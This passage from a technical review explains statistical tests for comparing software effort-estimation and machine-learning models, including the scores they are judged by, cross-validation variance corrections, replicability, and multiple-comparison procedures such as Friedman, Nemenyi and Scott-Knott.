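The random term u is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 0.79. Its mean is −σ²/2, which makes the average effort at a given size equal to 5.47 × size^1.05 hours.

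They drew 1,000 samples of 40 projects, with sizes spread evenly between 65 and 1,814 function points. On each sample, they used leave-one-out to compare estimation by analogy, with size as its only feature, against a regression of the same log-linear form as the population. They then counted how often each method had the lower average error. The table includes the mean balanced relative error, which divides each error by the smaller of the actual and estimated effort and so treats the two projects in the earlier example alike.

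| Score | Regression better | Analogy better |
|---|---|---|
| Error ÷ actual (MMRE) | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Absolute residual (MAR) | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Balanced relative error | 91.9% | 8.1% |
| Error ÷ estimate | 97.2% | 2.8% |

The population and the predictions' purpose were the same throughout, yet the choice of score was enough to reverse the result.

Analogy had an advantage in this comparison. For each sample, Myrtveit and colleagues tried every possible number of neighbours, k, and kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error on the score they then used to judge the two methods. The regression had no setting to adjust in this way. The lowest of many error estimates usually understates the true error, because it is low partly by chance. When Myrtveit and colleagues instead chose k by balanced relative error and judged the methods by the other scores, the pattern was similar but less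 consistent.

They attribute the MMRE result to this tuning, because a model adjusted to minimise MMRE predicts below the centre of the data, while least squares fits the centre. The size of the effect is hard to explain this way. For a project of 500 function points in this population, the mean effort is about 3,700 hours and the median 2,700. The prediction with the lowest expected MRE is the median multiplied by e^(−σ²), or about 1,500 hours. An average of similar projects' effort tends towards 3,700 hours, and no choice of k would reliably bring it down to 1,500. The 99.4% figure should be independently replicated before anyone relies on its exact size.

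Dividing the error by the estimate favoured the correct model most often, but it is also biased. For the same project, this measure is lowest on average when the prediction is the median multiplied by e^(σ²), or about 5,100 hours, so it favours overestimates as strongly as MMRE favours underestimates. The absolute residual is lowest on average when the prediction is the median.

### How far the simulation explains the dispute

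Even on the three scores without a strong bias toward high or low estimates (MAR, balanced relative error and a variant that divides by the larger of the actual and estimated values), analogy scored better in 8 to 31% of samples. A researcher with a single data set of 40 projects would have picked the wrong model that often.

Two independent studies of this population that both used MAR would disagree about 26% of the time. If one used MMRE and the other MAR, they would disagree about 84% of the time. But sampling luck alone would not produce the nine-to-seven split in Mair and Shepperd's review. If 20 studies had all used MAR on samples from this population, about 17 would have favoured regression. The review's more even split suggests that differences in scores, data and analysis also contributed.

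Myrtveit and colleagues considered the objection that analogy might be the better choice on some samples and regression on others. They answered that a manager's next project comes from the population, not the sample, so the aim is to find the model that suits the population. Their answer applies to learning procedures, but an unlucky sample could still produce a fitted regression that predicts new projects less accurately than analogy does. They knew the population, so they could have tested both fitted models on thousands of new projects to see how often this happened, but they only counted wins under cross-validation.

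The simulation's design also favoured regression. It used one predictor and one population, and the regression had exactly the right form, with only two coefficients to estimate. Supporters of analogy recommend it for cases where nobody knows the form of the relationship. *Using simulation to evaluate prediction techniques* compared regression, rule induction and nearest neighbours on simulated data, and found that accuracy depended significantly on the characteristics of the data set. Results differed more between two training sets from the same population as the data became messier and the relationship with the outcome more complex. Regression's 84.6% success rate on MAR is therefore specific to a simple case.

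Myrtveit and colleagues doubted that a different population or sample size would make the results consistent. This is plausible where the scores conflict, since more data would not change what each score measures. It is less convincing where the inconsistency comes from sampling error. If the sample grew from 40 to 160 projects and the gap in MAR stayed the same, the standard error would halve and regression would have the lower MAR in about 98% of samples. The gap might shrink, though, because analogy would have closer neighbours.

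### What a significance test could change

Myrtveit and colleagues ran no significance tests in the simulation, partly to reproduce the practice of the earlier studies. They expected that tests would leave some comparisons undecided but would not make the scores agree. Their win rates allow a rough estimate of what the tests would have shown.

If regression beats analogy on MAR in 84.6% of samples and the mean difference is roughly normally distributed, the expected difference is about one standard error from zero. A valid test at the 5% level would then find regression significantly better in about 17% of samples, analogy significantly better in about 0.1%, and no significant difference in the remaining 82% or so. Testing would therefore have prevented nearly all the false findings that analogy was better on MAR, and most papers would have had to report that 40 projects were too few to decide.

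The same calculation gives a much worse result for MMRE. A win rate of 99.4% puts the expected difference about 2.5 standard errors from zero, so the test would find analogy significantly better in about 71% of samples. Analogy does have the lower expected MMRE under this procedure, so these findings are not false positives in the statistical sense. The mistake is to assume that a lower MMRE means a better forecast. Shepperd used MMRE because it was common, and now regrets it. He later proposed standardised accuracy, which compares a model's MAR with that of random guessing.

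A test on the paired differences would not correct for the choice of k either. If analogy's errors are too low because the researcher picked whichever of 39 settings happened to give the lowest errors, the differences contain the same bias, and a larger data set can make the biased result look more significant. The remedy is to choose k again inside each training set, without using the held-out project.

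## Overlapping folds and the corrected t test (1998 to 2004)

Choosing k again inside each training set removes the bias from tuning, but a t test on the resulting errors can still indicate differences that do not exist, because the training sets in cross-validation overlap. Repeated random splits also test the same projects many times. Between 1998 and 2004, machine learning researchers measured how much these problems affect the test and proposed several corrections. They mostly studied classifiers, which assign each case to a category and are either right or wrong, but most of the reasoning also applies to absolute residuals.

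### Dietterich's five tests

In 1998, Dietterich compared five tests for deciding which of two learning algorithms produces more accurate classifiers from small training sets of a given size. He began with a simulation in which the two algorithms were equally accurate, so every significant result was a false positive. One test did so badly that he dropped it. He then ran real algorithms on realistic data to measure the Type I error rate and power of the other four.

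Two of the tests need only one split into training and test data. McNemar's test uses the test cases on which exactly one classifier is wrong. If only A is wrong on u cases and only B is wrong on v cases, the statistic is

(|u − v| − 1)² / (u + v)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With u = 15 and v = 5, it is 81/20, or 4.05. For effort forecasts, which are never simply right or wrong, the nearest equivalent is a paired t test on the absolute residuals of the held-out projects.

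The test for a difference of two proportions compares the two overall error rates as if each classifier had its own test set. Ignoring the pairing usually hides real differences, as it does in the Mann-Whitney test, but it can produce too many false positives when the classifiers fail on different cases. If each is wrong on 40% of cases and they are never wrong on the same one, the difference between their error rates varies more than the test assumes, and the Type I error rate is about 13% instead of 5%.

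The other three tests train the algorithms repeatedly. The resampled t test splits the data at random many times, records the difference in error on each test set, and runs a paired t test on these differences. The cross-validated t test uses the differences from ten folds instead. The 5×2 cv test, which Dietterich invented, uses five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation.

| Test | Type I error rate | Power |
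|---|---|---|
| McNemar | Low | Slightly below 5×2 cv |
| Difference of proportions | Too high in some simulated cases | Low |
| Resampled t | Very high | Dropped after the simulation |
| Ten-fold cross-validated t | Somewhat too high | Highest |
| 5×2 cv t | Acceptable | Slightly above McNemar |

The ten-fold test has high power partly because it rejects the null hypothesis too readily, which produces more correct detections as well as more false positives. Dietterich recommended the 5×2 cv test for algorithms that researchers can run ten times, and McNemar's test for those they can run only once.

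Dietterich himself pointed out that McNemar's test uses a single training set, so it cannot measure how much the result would change with another. All the test cases share the same two fitted models, so their paired differences can be correlated, like those of projects from one company. If the correlation between any two differences is only 0.01, the variance of the mean difference over 100 test cases is about twice what the test assumes. The test would then have a Type I error rate of about 17% for comparing the learning procedures, although it would still be valid for comparing those two fitted models.

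### Why random splits are worse than folds

Suppose a researcher has 90 projects and draws 30 random splits, each with 60 projects for training and 30 for testing. Each project then appears in about ten test sets, and any two test sets share about ten projects. If the 90 projects happen to suit procedure B, nearly all 30 splits will favour B. The t test treats these as 30 independent results. The researcher can make the standard error as small as they like by drawing more splits, even though there are still only 90 projects.

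In a single run of ten-fold cross-validation, each project is in exactly one test set. This removes the larger source of dependence and explains why the ten-fold t test fails less badly. The training sets still overlap, however. An unusually large project is in nine of the ten training sets, so if it distorts a regression's coefficients, it does so in much the same way in nine fitted models. The ten differences are then positively correlated, and their spread understates how much their average would change with a new sample of projects.

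How much this matters depends on the learning procedure. Dietterich cites Leo Breiman's finding that small changes to the training data can greatly change a decision tree. A procedure whose fitted model hardly changes when a few projects are added or removed would cause little trouble.

### Five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation

The 5×2 cv test avoids most of the overlap within each repetition. The researcher divides the data at random into two halves, trains both procedures on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves. Neither the training sets nor the test sets have a project in common. The researcher repeats this five times, which gives ten differences. Let dᵢ₁ and dᵢ₂ be the two differences in repetition i and d̄ᵢ their mean. The variance within the repetition is

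sᵢ² = (dᵢ₁ − d̄ᵢ)² + (dᵢ₂ − d̄ᵢ)²

and the test statistic is

t = d₁₁ / √( (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²) / 5 )

The analyst compares it with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, for which the 5% critical value is 2.57.

The numerator is a single difference, from the first half of the first repetition. The average of all ten would estimate the true difference better, but its variance, unlike that of a single difference, depends on the unknown correlations between repetitions. Using a single difference leaves the other nine out of the numerator and makes the result depend on which half happened to come first. The following invented differences in MAR, in person-hours, show how much the result can change.

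| Repetition | First half | Second half | s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50 | +40 | 50 |
| 2 | +90 | +10 | 3,200 |
| 3 | +45 | +55 | 50 |
| 4 | +60 | +35 | 312.5 |
| 5 | +30 | +70 | 800 |

The denominator is √(4,412.5/5), or 29.7 hours, so t = 50/29.7 = 1.68, which is not significant. With the same data and splits, t would have been 90/29.7 = 3.03, which is significant, if the second repetition had come first. It would have been 0.34 if the halves of that repetition had also been swapped.

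Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning*, noticed that the result could change with factors that should not affect it, and proposed a statistic that combines all ten differences:

F = Σ dᵢⱼ² / (2 Σ sᵢ²)

The analyst compares the F statistic with an F distribution with ten and five degrees of freedom, whose 5% critical value is 4.74. This distribution is only an approximation, even when the differences are independent and normal with mean zero, because the spread within repetitions contributes to both the numerator and the denominator. In the example, F = 27,975/8,825 = 3.17 regardless of the order of the repetitions, which is not significant. In Alpaydin's simulations, the combined test had both a lower Type I error rate and higher power than the original.

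Both versions also train on only half of the data at a time, a drawback that lecture notes from the University of Auckland mention. With 77 projects, the test compares procedures that learn from 38 or 39, while ten-fold cross-validation trains them on about 69. It is therefore riskier to assume that the difference between the procedures would be much the same with all 77. Dietterich suggested checking this assumption by running further cross-validations with even smaller training sets, though nobody can check it directly at the full size. The 5×2 cv test could favour the wrong procedure when one of them is a regression with many features, which may need more than 38 projects to forecast well.

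### Deriving the correction

In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio kept the many random splits and corrected the variance instead. For J splits, let dⱼ be the average difference between the two models' errors on the test set of split j. Each dⱼ has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ.

The variance of the sum of J such numbers consists of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, so it is Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of their mean:

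Var(d̄) = σ² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/J )

Only the second term shrinks as J grows. However many splits the researcher draws, the variance cannot fall below ρσ².

The ordinary t test estimates σ² by the sample variance S² of the J differences. If all the differences are positively correlated, each consists in effect of a part common to all the splits, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part raises or lowers every difference equally and adds nothing to their spread. On average, therefore,

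E[S²] = σ² (1 − ρ)

The t test thus makes two mistakes. It underestimates σ², and it divides by J as if the whole variance would average out. The right multiplier for S² is the true variance of the mean divided by the expected value of S²:

( ρ + (1 − ρ)/J ) / (1 − ρ) = 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)

The remaining difficulty is that ρ is unknown and hard to estimate. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by assuming that the error on a test case depends on that case and on the size of the training set, but not on which cases the training set contains. Each case then has a fixed difference in error, with variance v over the population, and dⱼ is simply the average over the cases in the test set. Its variance is v/n_test. Two random test sets drawn from the same n cases have n_test²/n cases in common on average, which makes their covariance v/n. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

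ρ = n_test / n

This is the share of the data held out for testing. Substituting it gives ρ/(1 − ρ) = n_test/n_train, and the corrected statistic is

t = d̄ / √( (1/J + n_test/n_train) S² )

with J − 1 degrees of freedom. It requires no more model fitting than the naive test, because only the multiplier changes from 1/J to 1/J + n_test/n_train.

### Significance by repetition

In ten-fold cross-validation, n_test/n_train is 1/9. The table gives both standard errors in terms of s, the standard deviation of the per-fold differences. The last column gives the Type I error rate of the naive test at the nominal 5% level, assuming the differences are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.1.

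| Repeats of ten-fold | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error | Ratio | Naive Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316s | 0.459s | 1.5 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.100s | 0.348s | 3.5 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.032s | 0.335s | 10.6 | 85% |

After ten repeats, a naive t of 3.5 has a p-value below 0.001, but the corrected t is about 1.0, which is no evidence of a difference. Going from ten repeats to 100 reduces the corrected standard error by only 4% but the naive one by more than two thirds. A researcher who uses the naive test can therefore make almost any observed difference significant by running more repeats.

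The ten projects in the first section's example illustrate the correction. Procedure B was better by 66 hours on average, the paired differences had a standard deviation of 70.6 hours, and the standard error was 22.3 hours. Suppose the researcher had instead used repeated five-fold cross-validation, with two projects in each fold, and that each project's difference was the same whichever projects were in the training set. The fold averages would have a standard deviation of about 45 hours. After ten repeats, the naive standard error would be about 6 hours and t would be above 10. The corrected standard error would be 23.4 hours and t would be 2.8. As repeats are added, the corrected standard error approaches √(2/8) × 44.7 hours, or 22.3 hours, which is the standard error from the original ten differences.

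That is exactly the standard error of the paired t test on the ten projects. The match follows from Nadeau and Bengio's assumption, under which the fold averages have a variance of (s_d²/n_test) × (n_train/n), where s_d is the standard deviation of the n paired differences. Multiplying this by n_test/n_train leaves s_d²/n. With many repeats, the corrected test therefore becomes the paired t test on individual projects. It removes the false gain from repetition but cannot detect differences smaller than the number of projects allows, about 0.32 standard deviations for 77 projects at 80% power.

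### The simulation on letter recognition

Nadeau and Bengio tested their correction on a data set of 20,000 images of printed letters. They drew 500 samples of 300 cases each and compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour rule, distorting the rule's distance measure until the two were about equally inaccurate. Because the full data set is much larger than the samples, they could closely estimate the true difference between the algorithms and see how often each test rejected that value at a nominal level of 10%.

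The comparison included a second new method, the conservative Z test, which estimates the variance without assuming a value for ρ. The researcher randomly splits the data in half and runs the whole cross-validated comparison on each half. The two results, a and b, come from different cases and are independent, so (a − b)²/2 is an unbiased estimate of the variance of a comparison on half of the data. Averaging over about ten random splits makes the estimate more stable. Nadeau and Bengio conjecture that the variance is usually larger for half of the data than for all of it, so the test should be conservative. It needs about ten times as much computation as the corrected t test.

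5×2 cv trains on 150 of the 300 cases. To compare the other tests with it fairly, Nadeau and Bengio also ran versions of them with 150 training and 30 test cases per split, which meant discarding 40% of the data. With their 15 splits, the formula above implies a Type I error rate of about 39% for the naive resampled t test, instead of 10%. They called the test's rate "ridiculously high". The t test on a single split also rejected too often. The corrected t test, the conservative Z test and 5×2 cv had rates that were either not significantly above 10% or only barely so.

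The 5×2 cv test was the least powerful of these three. The two new tests detected more real differences even with only 60% of the data, because they average over 15 splits instead of relying on one. With the more usual 270 training and 30 test cases, the new tests had Type I error rates close to or slightly below the nominal level, and similar power.

The result for the single split appears to contradict Dietterich, who found a low Type I error rate for McNemar's test, a close relative of this t test. The rate depends on how strongly the choice of training set affects the two algorithms, so it can vary across algorithms and data sets. Dietterich had advised using McNemar's test only when this effect is small.

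Nadeau and Bengio ran simulations with up to 25 splits and found that using more than 15 added little power. This is consistent with the formula, in which going from 15 to 25 splits reduces the corrected standard error by about 8% when each split holds out a tenth of the data.

### When the correction is too strict or too lax

The approximation ρ = n_test/n applies to random splits, in which test sets overlap by chance. The test sets in a single run of k-fold cross-validation don't overlap. If the choice of training cases had no effect, the ten differences from a 10-fold run would be uncorrelated, so the naive standard error would be correct and the corrected one would be 45% too large. With ten repeats, the corrected standard error would be only about 5% too large, because most pairs of folds would come from different runs and overlap much as random test sets do.

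Leave-one-out cross-validation is also a single run with no shared test cases. Its multiplier is 1/n + 1/(n − 1), slightly more than twice the usual 1/n, so under the same assumption the correction would reduce a 5% Type I error rate to about 0.6%. Leave-one-out is common in effort prediction, and applying the correction to it mechanically would hide many of the few differences that small data sets can reveal.

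The corrected test errs in the opposite direction when the choice of training cases does matter, because the true correlation is then higher than the test share. If the correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.1 in ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, the test would have a Type I error rate of about 18% at the nominal 5% level, which is far better than the naive test but still a considerable excess. The risk is greatest for procedures whose results change a lot when a few training cases change, such as decision trees, or regressions on data with one very large project. Nadeau and Bengio's simulation included a tree and showed no serious excess, but it had 300 cases, and the error on each could only be 0 or 1. Effort data sets are often smaller, and a single residual can outweigh dozens of others.

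The corrected t test also uses too many degrees of freedom when there are very few projects. It uses J − 1, so its critical value approaches 1.96 as the number of repeats grows. The equivalent paired t test has only n − 1 degrees of freedom, because the evidence comes from n projects. With ten projects, the paired test's critical value is 2.26, and using 1.96 instead raises the Type I error rate from 5% to about 8%. The effect is negligible with 77 projects.

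The correction also treats the projects as independent. In the earlier example, clustering by company reduced 125 web projects to the equivalent of about 32. In that case, the corrected standard error would be about half what it should be, because n_test/n_train accounts for reusing projects but not for similarities between them. The Bayesian tests that followed in the 2010s use the same value of ρ, so they have the same limits.

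### Why no estimate of the variance works for all data

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved, in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, that no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of the data. The correlation therefore cannot, in general, be estimated from the data without bias, though estimating it would be better than assuming it.

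The argument starts from the held-out errors, or the held-out paired differences, of n cases in k folds of m cases each. Three numbers describe how they vary together:

- σ² is the variance of a single error.
- ω is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, which come from the same fitted model.
- γ is the covariance of two errors in different folds, which come from fitted models with overlapping training sets.

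The variance of the cross-validated average is a weighted sum of all three:

Var = (1/n) σ² + ((m − 1)/n) ω + ((n − m)/n) γ

With 100 cases in ten folds, the weights are 0.01 on σ², 0.09 on the covariance within folds and 0.90 on the covariance between folds. The covariance between folds may be tiny for each pair of cases, but there are so many pairs that it can account for most of the variance of the estimate. If σ² is 1 and both covariances are zero, the variance of the estimate is 0.01. If both covariances are 0.01, it is 0.0199, about twice as large.

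The spread of errors within folds provides an estimate of σ² − ω, and the spread between fold averages provides one of ω − γ. Adding the same constant c to σ², ω and γ leaves both differences unchanged but increases the variance of the average by c, because the weights add up to one. The products of errors from different folds don't supply the missing information. Their expected value is γ + μ², where μ is the expected error that the researcher is trying to estimate, so an increase of c in γ has the same effect on it as an increase of c in μ².

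Suppose B's errors are about 60 hours lower than A's in every fold. B may be the better procedure, or the two may be equally good on average and this set of projects may happen to suit B, in every fold because the training sets overlap. We can't tell from one data set which explanation is right, and repeating the cross-validation doesn't help, because every repeat uses the same projects.

The formula also shows that the ordinary ten-fold estimate of the variance, S²/10, is too small by exactly γ on average. The ten-fold t test is therefore nearly right when γ is much smaller than the variance. Baygin and colleagues warned in 2026 that the standard deviation across folds, which many papers print after a ± sign, describes how the folds differ and does not necessarily measure uncertainty.

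The theorem rules out an unbiased variance formula that works for any procedure and any data without assumptions about them, but useful tests are still possible. The conservative Z test deliberately uses an estimate that is too large. This estimate is unbiased for the variance with samples half the size, where two independent halves are available. An estimate can also be close to unbiased for a restricted class of problems, and later theory has looked for conditions under which γ is small enough to ignore.

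### Would another random split give the same result?

Two researchers who use the same test to compare the same procedures on the same data can reach different conclusions if they divide the data differently, even if the test has a correct Type I error rate. In *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, Bouckaert and Frank (2004) argued that researchers should also judge a test by its replicability, which is low if the outcome depends strongly on the particular random partition.

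*Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments* (Bouckaert, 2004) expressed replicability as the probability that two runs of the same experiment on the same data set, with different random splits, agree on whether the difference is significant. The best estimate in a broad class is the share of agreeing pairs among all pairs of runs. If seven of ten runs are non-significant and three are significant, 21 + 3 of the 45 pairs agree, so the estimated replicability is 53%. The true value cannot be lower than 50%, the probability that two fair coin tosses agree.

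Bouckaert measured this on simulated data from four sources. The two algorithms were equally accurate on data from one source, which gives the Type I error rate, and differed in accuracy on data from the other three, which gives the power. The table shows the power for one of these three sources. Its last column shows the lowest average replicability, converted here from a scale on which 50% counts as zero. All rows except the last use the signed-rank test, which Bouckaert calls the rank sum test.

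| Differences that enter the test | Type I error rate | Power | Lowest replicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 14.8% | 48.0% | 67.0% |
| One k-fold run | 11.0% | 45.8% | 73.0% |
| Repeated k-fold, every fold | 55.2% | 88.0% | 80.9% |
| Repeated k-fold, one average per run | 59.8% | 90.2% | 78.2% |
| Repeated k-fold, sorted averages | 4.1% | 46.8% | 90.3% |
| Sorted averages with a t test | 4.5% | 51.7% | 90.8% |

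The rate of 55.2% when the test uses every fold of a repeated cross-validation is close to the 57% that the correlation formula gives for a naive t test after ten repeats. Averaging each run first, which was recommended in the machine learning software Weka, was even worse. Each run tests every case once, so the run averages differ only because each run divides the cases into folds at random. Their spread shows how reproducible the computation is but gives almost no information about how the result would change with other data.

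Bouckaert's remedy is to sort the fold differences within each run before averaging across runs. The lowest differences from all the runs are averaged together, then the second lowest, and so on, which leaves k values for the test. Sorting preserves the variation between folds, much of which cancels when the runs are averaged in arbitrary order. In a small example with three runs of three folds, averaging in arbitrary order gives differences of 5.55, 1.11 and −3.33 percentage points of accuracy. Sorting first gives 7.77, 1.11 and −5.55, which have the same mean but a 50% larger standard deviation.

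The sorted test looks different from the Nadeau-Bengio correction but has a similar threshold for significance. For roughly normal differences and many repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, the sorted test's standard error is about 0.30s, so with nine degrees of freedom the mean difference must exceed about 0.67s to be significant. The threshold for the corrected t test after ten repeats is 0.69s. Both tests use the stable mean from repeated cross-validation and a standard error that does not keep shrinking as repeats are added.

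High replicability is useful only if the Type I error rate is also correct. A test that never found a difference would be perfectly replicable. The naive t test would be nearly as replicable after thousands of repeats, because it would give almost the same wrong answer every time.

Low replicability, in contrast, lets researchers choose their result. A test would have the 73% replicability of a single k-fold run if each run on a given data set had a 16% chance of being significant. A researcher who tried five random seeds on such data would get at least one significant result 58% of the time, and readers who saw only that run could not know about the other four.

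## Many models, many data sets and Bayesian tests (2006 to 2017)

Testing more models, like trying more random seeds, creates more chances of a false positive. With k models there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so ten models make 45. If all ten were equally accurate and each test had a Type I error rate of 5%, a researcher would find 2.25 significant differences on average. The tests are not independent, because each model takes part in nine of them. For normally distributed errors that are equally correlated, the probability of finding at least one significant difference would be about 63%, compared with 90% if the tests were independent.

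### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. For 45 pairs, the threshold is 0.0011. This lower threshold makes real differences harder to detect. With 77 projects, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power rises from 0.32 to 0.47 standard deviations, and detecting a difference of 0.32 with the same power would take more than twice as many projects.

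Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's correction and loses less power. The analyst sorts the m p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, illustrated it by comparing a decision-tree learner with three tuned versions of itself. The p-values were 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0167 for all three, so only the first is significant. Holm's threshold for the second is 0.025, so the second is significant too.

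Demšar's three tests compared each tuned version with the default. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) covers more powerful corrections for comparing all pairs. Such corrections can use the logical links between pairs. For example, if models A and B differ, model C cannot be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining hypotheses of equality is true.

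### Each data set as one observation

Demšar reviewed papers from a leading machine learning conference from 1999 to 2003. Of the 491 papers, 174 (about 35%) compared the performance of at least two models. These papers used almost no significance tests other than pairwise t tests, and only a few papers a year corrected for the number of comparisons.

His alternative was to treat each data set as a single observation. The researcher cross-validates every model on every data set and keeps only the average score. The standard error is then based on the variation between data sets, so the overlap between folds no longer distorts it. Repeating the cross-validation makes each score more stable but does not increase the sample size, which is the number of data sets.

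For two models, Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the differences between their scores. He drew ten data sets at random from a collection of 40, repeated this 1,000 times, and found that the signed-rank test gave a significant result more often than the t test in almost all cases. Nobody knows which of the algorithms he compared was better, so this does not show that the additional significant results were correct.

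The signed-rank test ranks the sizes of the differences across data sets, so an effort data set recorded in person-hours would nearly always rank above one recorded in person-months. Researchers first have to put the errors on a common scale, for instance as a percentage of the error of random guessing.

Some researchers compare two models by counting only the data sets on which the difference is significant. Demšar objected with an imaginary case in which model A beats model B on all 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. The count of significant wins would be zero, yet the results would be overwhelming evidence that A is better.

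### The Friedman test and the critical difference

For more than two models, Demšar recommended the Friedman test. The analyst ranks the k models on each of N data sets, giving rank 1 to the best, and calculates each model's average rank Rⱼ. If the models are equally good, all the average ranks should be close to (k + 1)/2. The test statistic measures how far they are from it:

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ Σ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4 ]

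The analyst compares it with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, or converts it into an F statistic, which is less conservative. A significant result means only that some of the models differ. To find out which, the analyst can use the Nemenyi test, in which two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q √( k(k + 1) / (6N) )

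The constant q allows for the number of pairs. For five models it is 2.728, so with nine data sets

CD = 2.728 × √(30/54) = 2.03

Suppose that five models have average ranks of 1.56, 2.44, 3.00, 3.67 and 4.33 on nine data sets. The Friedman statistic is 16.6, above the critical value of 9.49. The first model is significantly better than the fourth and fifth, which are 2.11 and 2.78 ranks behind it. The results don't establish which model is better in the other eight pairs, including the first and second models.

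The critical difference grows quickly with the number of models:

| Models | 9 data sets | 20 data sets | 54 data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2.03 | 1.36 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 4.52 | 3.03 | 1.84 |

Reducing it to one rank for five models would take 38 data sets, far more than most effort studies use.

A researcher who plans in advance to compare one new model with the rest needs fewer tests than one who compares every pair, and so has more power. In Demšar's example, which compared four versions of a decision-tree learner on 14 data sets, the Friedman test was significant but no two versions differed significantly under the Nemenyi test. The largest gap in average rank was 1.18, below the critical difference of 1.25. When he compared the tuned versions only with the default, two of them were significantly better under Holm's procedure.

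These procedures are also easy to program wrongly. *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017) traces an error in a large benchmark's rankings to the benchmark's own code for the Nemenyi test. A reader had noticed that one method scored higher than another on all three products in a data set but received the lower rank score.

### When data sets share projects

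The approach assumes that the data sets are independent draws from a population of data sets, and that the researcher wants to know which model usually does better in that population. A data set with 15 projects counts as much as one with 499. The ranking on the smaller set may be mostly luck, but this mainly reduces the test's power, because two equally good models are equally likely to rank higher by luck.

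Data sets that share projects are a more serious problem. A researcher who treated successive versions of the growing web-project database as separate data sets would count many of the same projects several times. In the extreme case, where three of nine data sets are nearly identical, the nine provide about as much information as 5.4 independent ones, and a test at the 5% level has a Type I error rate of roughly 13%. The analyst has to merge the overlapping sets or keep only one of them, because neither more repetitions of cross-validation nor a Bonferroni correction accounts for the overlap.

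### Sorting models into groups

Pairwise tests can show that model A is significantly better than model C without showing a significant difference between model B and either one. Demšar argued that the data are then insufficient to tell which group B belongs to, and that B does not belong to both.

Mittas and Angelis (2013), in *Ranking and Clustering Software Cost Estimation Models through a Multiple Comparisons Algorithm*, brought to effort prediction a method that always produces separate groups, the Scott-Knott procedure. The analyst sorts the k models by average error and considers each of the k − 1 places where the list could be cut in two. For each cut, B is the variation between the two groups, which is the sum of each group's size times the squared distance between its mean and the overall mean. The analyst takes the cut with the largest B and calculates

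λ = π / (2(π − 2)) × B / s₀²

where s₀² estimates the variance of one model's average error. If λ exceeds the critical value of a chi-squared distribution with k/(π − 2) degrees of freedom, the analyst accepts the cut and repeats the procedure within each group. Otherwise the models stay together.

Suppose five models have MARs of 300, 320, 330, 410 and 430 hours on the same 40 projects. The best cut is between 330 and 410, with B = 12,813. Whether this cut is significant depends on how the analyst treats the projects. If each model's absolute residuals have a standard deviation of 400 hours, and the analyst treats the five sets of residuals as unrelated, s₀² is about 3,970. Then λ is 4.4, below the critical value of 10.1, so the test puts all five models in one group.

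Most of that spread comes from projects that are hard for every model. Treating each project as a block extends pairing to more than two models by subtracting the project's average error across the five models before estimating the variance. If the remaining standard deviation is 140 hours, s₀² falls to about 560 and λ rises to 31.6. The procedure now separates the first three models from the last two and makes no further cuts. But blocking does not make the projects independent, so clusters of projects from one company still lead to an underestimate of s₀².

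The groups can also suggest gaps that do not exist. If four models have errors of 300, 330, 360 and 390 hours and the data are precise enough to support only one split, that split falls between 330 and 360. The second and third models then belong to different groups, although their errors are no further apart than those of the first and second.

Later versions are designed to keep trivial differences from creating groups. The Scott-Knott ESD package on CRAN, the main archive of R software, also requires differences to be negligible within a group and non-negligible between groups. XAI4SE's online guide *(Step 5) Model Ranking* describes a version that uses medians and does not assume normal distributions.

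### Thirteen techniques on nine data sets

In *Data Mining Techniques for Software Effort Estimation*, Dejaeger, Verbeke and colleagues (2012) compared 13 techniques on nine data sets, one of the larger comparisons to use statistical tests. Six of the techniques were forms of linear regression, and the others included decision trees, neural networks, support vector machines and estimation by analogy. Ordinary regression on log-transformed data performed best. Choosing a small set of informative features, such as project size and characteristics of the development environment, typically improved accuracy significantly.

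The success of the logarithms is consistent with how strongly effort was skewed towards a few large projects. Skewness was 1.97 in the Desharnais data and 4.89 in a data set from the European Space Agency, compared with zero for a normal distribution. The use of logarithms may also explain part of the earlier dispute. Dejaeger and colleagues point out that Shepperd and Schofield, who found analogy better than regression, did not use logarithms in their regression, while Myrtveit and Stensrud did.

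Using nine data sets also makes it harder to pick only those that suit a favoured method, a concern that Dejaeger and colleagues quote from Kitchenham and Mendes. Nine is still few for ranking 13 techniques, because the Nemenyi critical difference would be 6.1 ranks and the largest possible gap is 12. A study of this size can separate the best techniques from the worst, but has little power to distinguish the top two.

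### Verdicts that depend on the other models

A model's average rank depends on which other models are in the study. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) showed in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* that the Nemenyi test and related tests can therefore give a different result for the same two models when the other models in the study change, even if the two models' own results stay the same.

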